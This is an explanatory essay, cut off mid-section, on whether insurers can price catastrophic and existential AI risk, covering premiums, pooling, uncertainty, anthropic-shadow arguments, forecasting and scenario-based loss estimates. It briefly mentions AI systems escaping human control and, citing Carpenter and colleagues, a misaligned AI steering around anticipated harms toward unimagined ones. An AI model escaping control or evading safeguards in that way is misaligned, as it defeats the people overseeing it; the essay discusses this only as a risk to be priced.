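# Pricing Catastrophic and Existential AI Risk for Insurance: Can It Be Measured, and Who Can Calculate It?

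## How an insurer turns a risk into a price

In an insurance contract, a buyer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for a specified loss if it occurs. Pricing catastrophic AI risk means calculating the premium for a disaster that an advanced AI system causes or helps someone to cause, such as a software failure that halts thousands of businesses on the same day, an attack with an engineered disease or, at the extreme, human extinction. Insurers already sell some cover for smaller AI failures. Lawyers and economists have also proposed making AI developers pay in advance for the risk of larger ones, partly to have money ready for victims and partly because a charge that rises with the danger gives developers a reason to reduce that danger.

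### The parts of a premium

Underwriting is the work of deciding whether to insure a risk, on what conditions and at what price. In its simplest form the price is a sum:

premium = expected loss + risk load + expenses

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over all the losses that could occur. A $100,000 house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year has an expected loss of $100. Insurers usually estimate expected loss from records of past losses. Kunreuther (1998), in *Paying the Price*, gives the example of 100,000 wooden houses with a total of $20 million in fire damage in a year, or $200 a house. Underwriters then adjust the price for each house for factors such as the distance to the nearest hydrant.

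The risk load is the amount an insurer adds to the price for uncertainty. Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*, divide it into an allowance for the ordinary fluctuation of losses around their average and an allowance for error in estimating that average. The second allowance is small for houses but may be most of the price for AI. The price also includes the expenses of selling the policy, inspecting the customer and handling claims.

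*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as moving money or changing software with little human oversight. Its lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance. The formula multiplies severity, probability and amount of use. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, its sector and the chance that many customers suffer a loss at once, and divides by one minus the profit margin. Multiplying suits fairly frequent, fairly small losses, but it can mislead for a rare and enormous loss because the cost of keeping money ready to pay does not shrink along with the probability.

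### Why pooling works, and when it stops working

An insurer is supposed to become more stable by taking on other people's uncertainty. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984) calls this the insurance company's paradox and resolves it with the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent losses varies much less than any one of them.

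Suppose an insurer sells *n* policies, each of which pays an amount *L* with probability *p*, independently of the others. Expected total losses are *nLp*. The variance of the total is *nL*²*p*(1 − *p*), and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is the square root of that. Dividing the standard deviation by expected losses gives the relative standard deviation:

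√((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects 100 claims a year, and in about 19 years out of 20 it will get between 80 and 120. The standard deviation of its total losses is about 10% of the expected total. With a single policy, the standard deviation is about 995% of the expected loss, because the insurer pays either nothing or 100 times the expected loss.

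The difference directly affects the price. Suppose investors want 5% a year on money they stand to lose, and the insurer keeps a reserve of three standard deviations above expected losses. For the pool, that reserve is about $30 million, or $3,000 a policy, and paying the investors adds $150 to each policy's expected loss of $10,000. The seller of the single policy needs nearly the whole $1 million in reserve and must add about $50,000.

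The number of policies an insurer needs to pool depends on how rare the loss is. Kunreuther's textbook illustration of pooling, which uses the $100,000 house, suggests that a modest number is enough, but its variance formula leaves out one factor of *L*. With the correct formula, the standard deviation of an insurer's total losses on 1,000 such houses is still about as large as its expected loss. Rare events need very large pools, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models.

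Independence between policies matters even more. If the losses on any two policies have a correlation of just 1%, the relative standard deviation for the pool of 10,000 rises from 10% to about 100%, and selling another million policies barely lowers it. Earthquakes and city fires usually pose this problem. Kunreuther recounts that the New York fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurers out of business. AI poses a similar problem, which insurers call accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They add that when the largest possible loss is much larger than the rest of an insurer's business, each new policy can add more exposure to catastrophe than its premium covers.

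### When nobody knows the probability

So far we have taken the 1% probability as given. But suppose an insurer sells a single cover of $10 billion against an AI disaster whose annual probability is known only to lie somewhere between 0.01% and 5%. The expected loss could then be anywhere from $1 million to $500 million a year.

Taking the midpoint of the range does not settle the expected loss, because two defensible midpoints give results that differ by a factor of eleven. The ordinary midpoint, about 2.5%, gives an expected loss of roughly $250 million. The geometric midpoint, a natural choice for someone who thinks in factors of ten, is about 0.22% and gives $22 million.

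The insurer then adds a risk load. If it set aside the full $10 billion and paid investors the same 5% as before, the load would be $500 million whatever the probability. The price before expenses would run from $501 million to $1 billion, and a developer who believed the lower probability would be paying about 500 times the expected loss and would probably decline. An insurer with plenty of other business could charge less by using the same capital to back hurricane policies too, provided the AI disaster did not happen in the same year as the hurricane or reduce the value of the insurer's investments.

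Underwriters appear to charge more when experts disagree about a risk. Kunreuther describes a survey of 896 underwriters about insuring a factory against an earthquake. When experts disagreed about both the probability and the size of the loss, the underwriters' premiums were 1.43 to 1.77 times what they charged when both were known. Each scenario had only 6 to 23 respondents, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, the underwriters were responding to moderate disagreement among experts, and a markup of that size would be far too small to cover a 500-fold error.

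Economists have names for these states of knowledge. In *risk*, in the narrow sense, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known, as in roulette. In *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, as when drawing from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. In *deep ambiguity*, even the list of outcomes is incomplete, as if the urn might hold something other than balls. The $10 billion cover is a case of Knightian uncertainty, or a mild form of it, since it at least has bounds. A policy that covered any harm from interactions among millions of AI agents would be closer to deep ambiguity, because nobody can yet list all the ways those interactions might go wrong.

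Insurers can reasonably respond to risk by raising the price, but this works poorly under deep ambiguity, when they don't know what they would be charging for. They tend to limit coverage instead. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2014) found this in the young market for cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches. Insurers had responded to scarce data by making customers bear a large first part of any loss and by capping payments at about $50 million. Many buyers doubted that the remaining coverage was worth having. There is dispute over whether anyone can narrow the range of probability estimates for an AI disaster, and over whether such a probability means anything.

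### What the buyer knows, does and can pay

An insurer that estimates the average probability correctly can still lose money, because customers differ in risk and may change their behavior once they have cover.

*Adverse selection* occurs when buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, so those at highest risk are the most eager to buy. In Kunreuther's example, half the customers have a 10% chance of losing $100 and half have a 30% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges the average expected loss, $20. This price attracts the high-risk customers, who expect to lose $30, but is a poor deal for the low-risk ones, who expect to lose $10. If only the high-risk half buys, the insurer loses an average of $10 per policy. Raising the price to $30 stops the loss but leaves the low-risk customers without cover. The insurer can instead inspect each customer, which costs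 money, or offer a choice of contracts under which lower-risk customers reveal themselves by accepting less cover. With AI, the hidden differences can be large. Trout and colleagues compare two voice agents that give financial advice and look much alike from the outside, although only one has reliable output filters and human oversight.

*Moral hazard* is the tendency of customers to take less care once they are insured. If a customer's chance of losing $100 rises from 10% to 30% after buying insurance, an insurer that charged $10 for the policy loses an average of $20 per policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several defenses. Insurers can leave the customer with part of the loss, monitor behavior, adjust the premium to the individual customer, require safety practices, and refuse to pay when the customer has broken the policy's terms. As an early example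 of requiring safety practices, Spinners Mutual insured only premises with automatic sprinklers in nineteenth-century New England. Insurance scholars have long disagreed about whether such measures more than make up for the carelessness that insurance encourages, and Trout argues that the answer depends on the kind of risk, customer and insurer.

A company is *judgment-proof* when it could not pay the damages a court might award against it. The threat of those damages then does little to deter it. For example, a developer with $20 billion in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected cost is $200 million a year. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and halves the probability would spare the public $1 billion a year in expected harm but save the developer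 only $100 million. A developer looking only at its own accounts would not buy the safeguard, and for the same reason it would not volunteer to buy $200 billion of liability cover. Even an accurate premium has no effect if the developer is free not to buy the insurance, so Trout argues that AI developers should have to carry insurance against catastrophic losses.

### Which risks insurers accept

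The standard test of whether private companies can insure a risk comes from a 1982 book by Baruch Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re. (A reinsurer sells insurance to insurers.) It has nine criteria, which Biener and Eling sort into actuarial, market and societal groups. In plain words:

1. Losses happen at random and independently of one another, and the insurer can estimate their probability.
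2. The largest possible loss would not bankrupt the insurer.
3. The average loss per event is moderate.
4. Losses happen often enough to learn from.
5. Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive.
6. The premium gives the insurer a sufficient return on its capital, and buyers can afford it.
7. The cap on payments is one that both sides can accept.
8. The cover is consistent with public policy and does not, for example, reward crime.
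9. The law allows it.

Later authors have altered Berliner's list. Biener and Eling replace his requirement of frequent losses with a requirement of many policyholders, arguing that frequent losses cost too much to process. They also require only that the premium cover the insurer's costs, including the cost of capital. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes eight criteria to Berliner, leaving out legal restrictions, and condenses them to six for its own use. The number of criteria matters less than the choice between frequent losses and many policyholders, because a new technology can acquire millions of users long before it has a record of disasters. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) repeats a verdict, based on the nine-part version, that generative AI fails three of the criteria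 outright.

Risks meet the criteria to varying degrees, and an insurer with a larger appetite for risk will accept some that another refuses. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee a market. Kunreuther points out that an insurer may be able to identify a risk and set a premium for it, yet find no price that both covers its costs and attracts enough buyers.

### Three sizes of AI loss

How badly a risk fails the test depends heavily on its size. The dollar limits below are rules of thumb from Trout and colleagues.

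| Size of loss | Rough limits | Example from AI | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurable catastrophe | Hundreds of millions of dollars to about $50 billion | A fault at one model supplier disrupts thousands of businesses | Private insurers, within limits |
| Societal-scale | Above $50 billion | A terrorist group uses AI to make and release a pathogen | Mostly governments |
| Existential | No meaningful dollar figure | Humans lose control of an advanced AI system and die out | Nobody |

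For comparison, they estimate that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. The September 11, 2001 attacks cost the country roughly $150 billion in today's money, and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion. The societal-scale category is therefore very wide. The $50 billion boundary is also approximate, since the same authors expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers already.

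Insurers apply the word "catastrophic" to events from a few hundred million dollars upward, while people who work on AI policy often reserve it for what the table lists as societal-scale. Existential risk covers human extinction and a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, which some people might survive. After a $20 trillion pandemic, victims could still be compensated and governments could still borrow. Extinction would leave no claimant or insurer, and the loss would have no market value to use as the "size" in probability times size.

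A clerk can look up every term in the premium for a house fire, but for the larger AI losses each term is an open question. Insurers would need to estimate the yearly probability of an event that has never happened, how large the loss would be, and what unit to measure it in. They would also need to know what an inspector could measure in an AI system to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, and whether that measurement would stay reliable once money depended on it. It is also unsettled whether the premium should rest on the estimate of an underwriter, a forecaster or a jury, or on the price at which investors will accept the risk.

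## Whether an event that has never happened can have a usable probability

Car insurers can estimate the chance of a crash from records of millions of past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the published probabilities are little better than guesses and that governments should not act on them.

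They do not object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event, or to companies using such numbers privately. They are concerned about governments using them, because governments have to justify costly restrictions to the people who bear them. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by counting similar past cases (induction), calculating from a theory (deduction), or offering a personal judgment backed by a good track record. They conclude that all three methods fail for human extinction caused by AI. Much of the argument also applies to societal-scale AI disasters, which have no precedent either.

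### Counting past cases

To use induction, an insurer picks a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to serve as a guide. For a driver, this might be people of a similar age who drive the same type of car in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the choice of data, which is accurate enough for car insurers. Car insurers also learn from claims within a year or so whether they have charged too little.

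Human extinction from AI has no obvious reference class. People have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all of these because none bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans and whether humans would lose control of it. The probability estimate depends largely on which class is chosen. AI looks safe if we count it as one more invention, since no invention has yet killed everyone, but much more dangerous if we count it as the arrival of a more intelligent species, since less intelligent species have often died out.

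Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a difference of degree, because no event has a single correct reference class. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who defends using reference classes even for events as unusual as the collapse of the Soviet Union. But the degree matters a great deal when setting a price. An insurer's profit margin can absorb a 20% error, whereas the highest probability for the $10 billion cover in the previous section was 500 times the lowest.

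Another approach is to count the years humanity has survived. This count is subject to observation selection, because people can only observe a history in which humanity survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore make potentially fatal events look rarer than they are. If an asteroid 100 km across had hit the Earth in the last million years, for example, nobody would be here to discover the crater.

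In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a probability *P* of striking during some past period, and humanity has a probability *Q* of surviving it. The probability that the catastrophe struck, given that people are alive today to ask, is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to 1 in 11, or about 9%. The true chance was 5.5 times the estimate from survivors' records. As *Q* approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record is no basis for confidence about events that nobody would survive.

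The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion probably isn't. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, points out that survival is itself evidence that the danger is low, and shows that this cancels the supposed bias. Suppose a geologist finds one giant eruption in the last eleven periods and knows that each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Compare two hypotheses, that the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 and that it is 1 in 11:

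- Among worlds with survivors, a record of one eruption in eleven periods is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. This is the anthropic shadow.
- Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Humanity would have had a 39% chance of getting through, compared with 0.14%.

Overall, the evidence favors the lower chance by about 72 to 1. The geologist would get exactly the same result by treating the eruptions like coin tosses and ignoring that they could have killed anyone.

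Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) had made a similar argument using Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. If surviving the first shot were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, the player would have no reason to keep it rather than switch. But players who keep their gun survive two rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive about once in 1,000 games. Crisford could defend the anthropic shadow only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. Thomas's reply also needs an assumption, that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when those chances affect how many people exist. Philosophers dispute this, but it seems easier to accept than the two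 Crisford needed.

This is little help to an AI underwriter because the relevant record is so short. Surviving ten years of using a technology rules out, at 95% confidence, only annual extinction probabilities above about 26%. Ruling out those above 1% would take about 300 years, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout. Ćirković and colleagues write mainly about natural risks and expect deep history to reveal little about most man-made ones.

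### Calculating from a theory

Asteroid impacts are Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an extinction risk that scientists can quantify, even though no human has ever witnessed an impact that large. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture around the world.

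An insurer could extrapolate from small AI losses to large ones in the same way, but the result would depend heavily on how quickly losses become rarer as they grow, which would be difficult to estimate from only a few years of small losses. Suppose AI failures cause ten losses a year above $10 million. If losses become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, a loss above $100 billion would occur about once in 1,000 years. If they become only five times rarer, it would occur about once in 60 years, and if they become twenty times rarer, about once in 16,000 years.

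It also isn't clear that small and large AI losses belong on the same curve. Large asteroids obey the same physics as small ones, but a chatbot that promises a customer the wrong refund may have little in common with an AI system that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the unknowns in AI concern technological progress and government, for which nobody has a reliable mathematical model. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people could control such an AI.

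Suppose a developer did produce a convincing calculation that its system was safe. The underwriter would still have to allow for the possibility that the calculation was wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument behind the calculation is sound:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

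The calculation supplies only one of these numbers, P(*X*|*A*), which is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second part of the formula is then 1 in a million and the first part is negligible, so the reader should put the risk about 1,000 times higher than the report does.

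A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide possible errors into three kinds:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay produces heat.
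- **Model:** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- **Calculation:** One safety argument for a particle collider has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

One of Ord and colleagues' examples is now in doubt. Physicists had argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays constantly cause more violent collisions without destroying the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, objected that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, and instead used the ages of planets to calculate a limit on the risk. Ord and colleagues describe this as the discovery of a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument, after a collider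 had been running for five years. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, there was no flaw. Thomas calculates that survival alone gives a stronger limit than Tegmark and Bostrom's method, with an average of at least 4.5 billion years between disasters rather than 2.5 billion. Experts evidently struggle to agree on whether an argument is sound, even after years of examining it.

The correction matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a collider would create a dangerous black hole. A careful reader would treat 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ the same way, because the chance of an error in the physics is much larger than either. Independent arguments can reduce the chance of relying on such an error. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being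 flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, provided that they do not share a hidden mistake.

When the calculated risk is already substantial, correcting for possible flaws in the argument behind it may change it only slightly. Ord and colleagues give the example of an increase from 10% to 10.001%. That assumes flaws are rare, but an argument about how future AI systems will behave could easily have an even chance of being wrong. If such an argument gives a risk of 10%, and nobody knows what the risk is if the argument is wrong, the overall risk could be anywhere from 5% to 55%.

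The chance that a risk calculation is flawed can account for most of the price of insurance. Suppose a developer calculates a 1 in a million annual chance of a $10 billion disaster, which is an expected annual loss of $10,000. An underwriter thinks there is a 10% chance that the calculation is flawed and, if it is, a 1% annual chance of disaster. The expected loss rises to about $10 million a year, nearly all of it from the underwriter's doubts about the calculation. The formula shows why the developer's number is too low, but the underwriter's 10% and 1% have to come from somewhere else. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong.

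### Asking people for a judgment

If neither records nor theory can provide a probability, forecasters have to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates based on judgment *subjective probabilities* and note that those from different groups of well-informed forecasters can differ by a factor of 100 or more. They also doubt that track records can show whose estimates to trust when events are rare, and they offer a thought experiment to show why.

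Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to distinguish two hypothetical forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading probabilities. With the Brier score, another standard measure, it would take about a trillion.

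Those figures are too discouraging, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, the logarithmic score needs only about 100,000 questions. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, it needs only about 1,000. Researchers could catch a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small risks by testing forecasters on enough unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is harder to answer. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because there is no reason to think that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting alien landings. There may also be no reason to think that it carries over to predicting human extinction from AI.

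Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving probabilities for events that have never happened. Alexander views a probability as a more precise way of saying "unlikely", which does not indicate how much evidence the speaker has. In his example, the probability of heads is 50% for both a fair coin and a coin biased toward an unknown side, although we know much more about the fair coin.

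This is right for someone who has to make a single bet, but an insurer would have to charge different prices for the two coins. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies that each pay $100 if a toss comes up heads. With a fair coin, it will pay between about 4,900 and 5,100 claims in 19 cases out of 20. If every toss uses the same biased coin, which is equally likely to be one that lands heads 30% of the time or one that does so 70% of the time, it will pay either about 3,000 claims or about 7,000. The expected loss is the same, but the biased coin requires a much larger reserve and a larger risk load. The insurer also has to worry about customers who know which way the coin is biased. Alexander suggests that anyone who cares how much evidence lies behind a probability can ask, and an insurer has to ask because it also bears the risk that the probability is wrong.

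A contract or law that bases a payment on the probability itself would also be hard to enforce, because a court would have no objective number to use. For example, a law might charge a developer each year according to the probability that its AI will cause human extinction. A *frequentist* defines probability as how often something happens over many trials, and there have been no trials. A *Bayesian* defines it as a degree of belief that depends on a person's information, so the developer and the regulator can each have their own. A year of survival would not settle the dispute, since it is likely whether the annual risk is 0.01% or 5%.

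Ordinary insurance avoids this dilemma because the contract states a premium in dollars, so the buyer and the insurer never have to agree on the probability. They may trade because they disagree about it. When a payment has to depend on a probability, the parties can name someone to decide it, such as a panel of experts, much as they might name an arbitrator. That gives the court a definite number, though not necessarily an accurate one, and gives each side a reason to influence the panel.

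### When a rough number is good enough

Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgments, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either.

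Suppose a regulator can require a $1 billion testing program that would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The program is worth its cost, on average, if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A regulator who rejects it because of the cost is acting as if the chance were lower, even without stating a number. A range of estimates may be enough to decide. If every credible estimate falls between 0.5% and 10%, the regulator can require the tests without resolving the disagreement. If the estimates run from 0.01% to 5%, they fall on both sides of 0.2%, and the regulator has to decide which mistake would be worse.

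This argument is much weaker for an insurer, which can decline to offer a policy. An insurer also needs a narrower range of probabilities. A regulator would make the same decision anywhere between 0.5% and 10%, but the expected loss on a policy varies by a factor of 20 across that range. An insurer can still sell policies when the range is wide by capping its payments, as cyber insurers did. With a cap of $10 million, even a 5% probability means an expected loss of only $500,000 a year, but the policy would do almost nothing for the victims of a $1 trillion disaster.

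Insurers already price some rare events. Prize indemnity insurance covers contest organizers in case somebody wins an unlikely prize, such as one for a hole in one. A hole in one is rare at any particular tournament, but golfers around the world score enough of them to provide good statistics. Hurricane insurers also have long records, though a bad season can still cause them large losses. These markets show that rare events can be insurable, but not that insurers can price an event with no record and no reliable theory. Even if an insurer quoted a premium for such an event, most of it might be risk load, so the premium would reveal little about the probability.

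Extinction also makes the regulator's calculation harder because the loss may be infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. If extinction is infinitely bad, any probability above zero would justify any expense, so the estimate would no longer matter. Price replies that the objection does not apply because the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is fair if one accepts the estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has justified them. A regulator can avoid the problem by assigning a large but finite value to the loss, though it would then have to justify that value.

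Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. Requiring developers to report serious incidents is probably one such policy. They also maintain that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer a related objection by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

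The same principle is a stronger objection to compulsory insurance than to voluntary insurance. An insurer that sells AI cover based on a guess is risking its own money, and a developer that finds the price absurd can refuse to pay it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave room for private decisions of this kind. If the law requires developers to buy cover, as Trout recommends for catastrophic losses, the state is imposing a cost that depends on a disputed probability, and their objection applies in full. A government could justify the requirement itself without a precise estimate, for example by arguing that a developer should be able to pay for the harm it causes. But setting the premium would still require a precise estimate, because doubling the probability doubles the expected loss.

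A premium also has to be for a particular customer and period. Suppose everyone agreed that AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next hundred years. If the risk were constant, that would be about 0.05% a year for the whole industry. An insurer would still have to divide it among developers and work out how much each one's precautions reduced it. For an asteroid, scientists can calculate the risk as if humans did nothing and then ask how much a defense would help. AI has no such baseline, because developers make their systems more controllable as part of building a product that customers will buy. The 5% figure could be of some use to a regulator deciding whether the industry needs stricter rules, but an underwriter deciding what to charge one developer next year would need to know much more about what that developer was doing.

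## Estimating losses from scenarios and causal models

An underwriter who has no record of losses can still estimate the expected loss by splitting it into parts, usually how often a disaster happens and how much each one costs. The underwriter can also list the steps that have to go wrong before anyone suffers a loss and estimate how likely each one is. In December 2025, researchers published two proposals for estimating losses from advanced AI this way. One starts from detailed disaster scenarios, and the other from diagrams of cause and effect.

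### Frequency and severity

Insurers often model catastrophes as a *compound Poisson process*. Disasters arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a loss *Z* of random size. If *N*(*t*) disasters happen in *t* years, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = Σ *Z*ᵢ, summed from *i* = 1 to *N*(*t*)

The simplest version assumes that the rate is constant, that one disaster does not make another more likely, and that every loss comes from the same distribution. If the average loss per disaster is ξ, with a standard deviation of σ, then for one year

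expected loss = λξ

variance = λ(ξ² + σ²)

Suppose AI failures cause a disaster about once every five years, so the annual rate λ is 0.2. Nine in ten of these disasters cost $100 million, and the tenth costs $2 billion. The average disaster costs $290 million, so the expected loss is $58 million a year. About 82% of years pass without any disaster. The standard deviation of the annual loss is about $286 million, nearly five times the expected loss.

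An insurer that did not know these numbers would estimate λ by dividing the number of past disasters by the years of observation, and ξ by averaging the losses. There is an 82% chance that no $2 billion disaster happens in ten years. Insurers that had seen none would on average estimate the expected loss at $18 million a year, less than a third of the true figure.

The method fails when there are no disasters on record, because the estimated rate is zero and there are no losses to average. The variance of the estimated rate is the true rate, λ, divided by the years of observation, so an insurer that substitutes its estimate of zero for λ also gets a variance of zero. That margin of error is misleading because it implies that a few years without a disaster prove disaster impossible.

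### Adding imagined disasters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose filling the gap with disasters that people have imagined in detail. They worry about deep ambiguity and about what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Cyber insurance has not solved this. A review cited in the paper found that even its advanced pricing methods rely almost entirely on observed losses.

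They divide disasters into three groups. *Observed* disasters have already happened. *Imagined* disasters have not happened, but somebody has described them in enough detail to analyze. *Unimagined* disasters are those that, in their phrase, God alone knows. Writing a new scenario moves a disaster from unimagined to imagined.

The work proceeds in rounds. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a government body, writes a story about an AI disaster. A separate group of underwriters then estimates how often such a disaster would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds the result to a running total, publishes the story and the total, and starts another round. Carpenter and colleagues call the total the *process-knowable risk estimate*, or PKRE:

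PKRE = λξ for observed disasters + λξ for imagined disasters

Suppose observed disasters cost an average of $20 million a year, and the agency has written three scenarios:

| Imagined disaster | Underwriters' yearly probability | Underwriters' loss estimate | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | $3 billion | $30 million |
| B | 1 in 500 | $20 billion | $40 million |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million |

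The PKRE is $100 million a year, made up of $20 million from past losses and $80 million of imagined risk. An analyst who used only past losses would estimate $20 million. Carpenter and colleagues compare the PKRE with the estimate of a somewhat better analyst, who picks up a fraction π of the imagined risk without any organized effort. If π is a quarter, this analyst adds $20 million of imagined risk and reaches a total of $40 million. The general formula for the difference between this estimate and the PKRE is (π − 1)λξ, which here is −$60 million.

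Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall the analyst's bias. But they measure it against the PKRE rather than the true risk, so the result mostly restates that the analyst counted less. If the underwriters had exaggerated every expected loss in the table by a factor of four, the three scenarios would really cost $20 million a year, the analyst's total of $40 million would be exactly right, and the PKRE would be 2.5 times too high.

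The model allows for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes they average out to zero. There is no obvious reason for this to hold for disasters that never happen, since nothing corrects an underwriter whose estimates are always too high. The underwriters in Kunreuther's survey charged more when experts disagreed, and underwriters might do the same here without meaning to.

The main safeguard against exaggeration is that one group writes the scenarios and another, the underwriters, sets the odds, because a writer who wants to be memorable has a reason to make the disaster larger. This works only if the underwriters become more skeptical as the claimed damage grows. If a writer raises the damage from $10 billion to $1 trillion, the underwriters have to cut the probability by a factor of 100 to keep the expected loss the same. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the case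 where the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. A single inflated scenario could then push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to balance it.

The model also assumes that disasters occur independently, although Carpenter and colleagues expect real attacks to cluster, for example after criminals discover a new weakness in common software. Clustering might leave the expected loss unchanged, but insurers would need much larger reserves. The model also requires the average loss to be finite, so it cannot handle extinction if extinction counts as infinitely bad.

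Carpenter and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might avoid the harms people had prepared for and choose one nobody had imagined. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though that would conflict with publishing each scenario so that others can learn from it.

The PKRE also leaves out unimagined disasters. Writing more scenarios does not show how much risk remains from them, and Carpenter and colleagues admit that a long list could make an analyst overconfident. They derive a rule for stopping when the next round of writing would cost more than it is worth. But the value of that round depends on a disaster nobody has thought of yet, so an agency would have to guess it.

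### Costing a bomb in Atlanta

Insurers already do part of this work for terrorism. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks and collects information from them through requests known as data calls. One data call described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, date, hour, bomb size and wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers inside the contaminated area.

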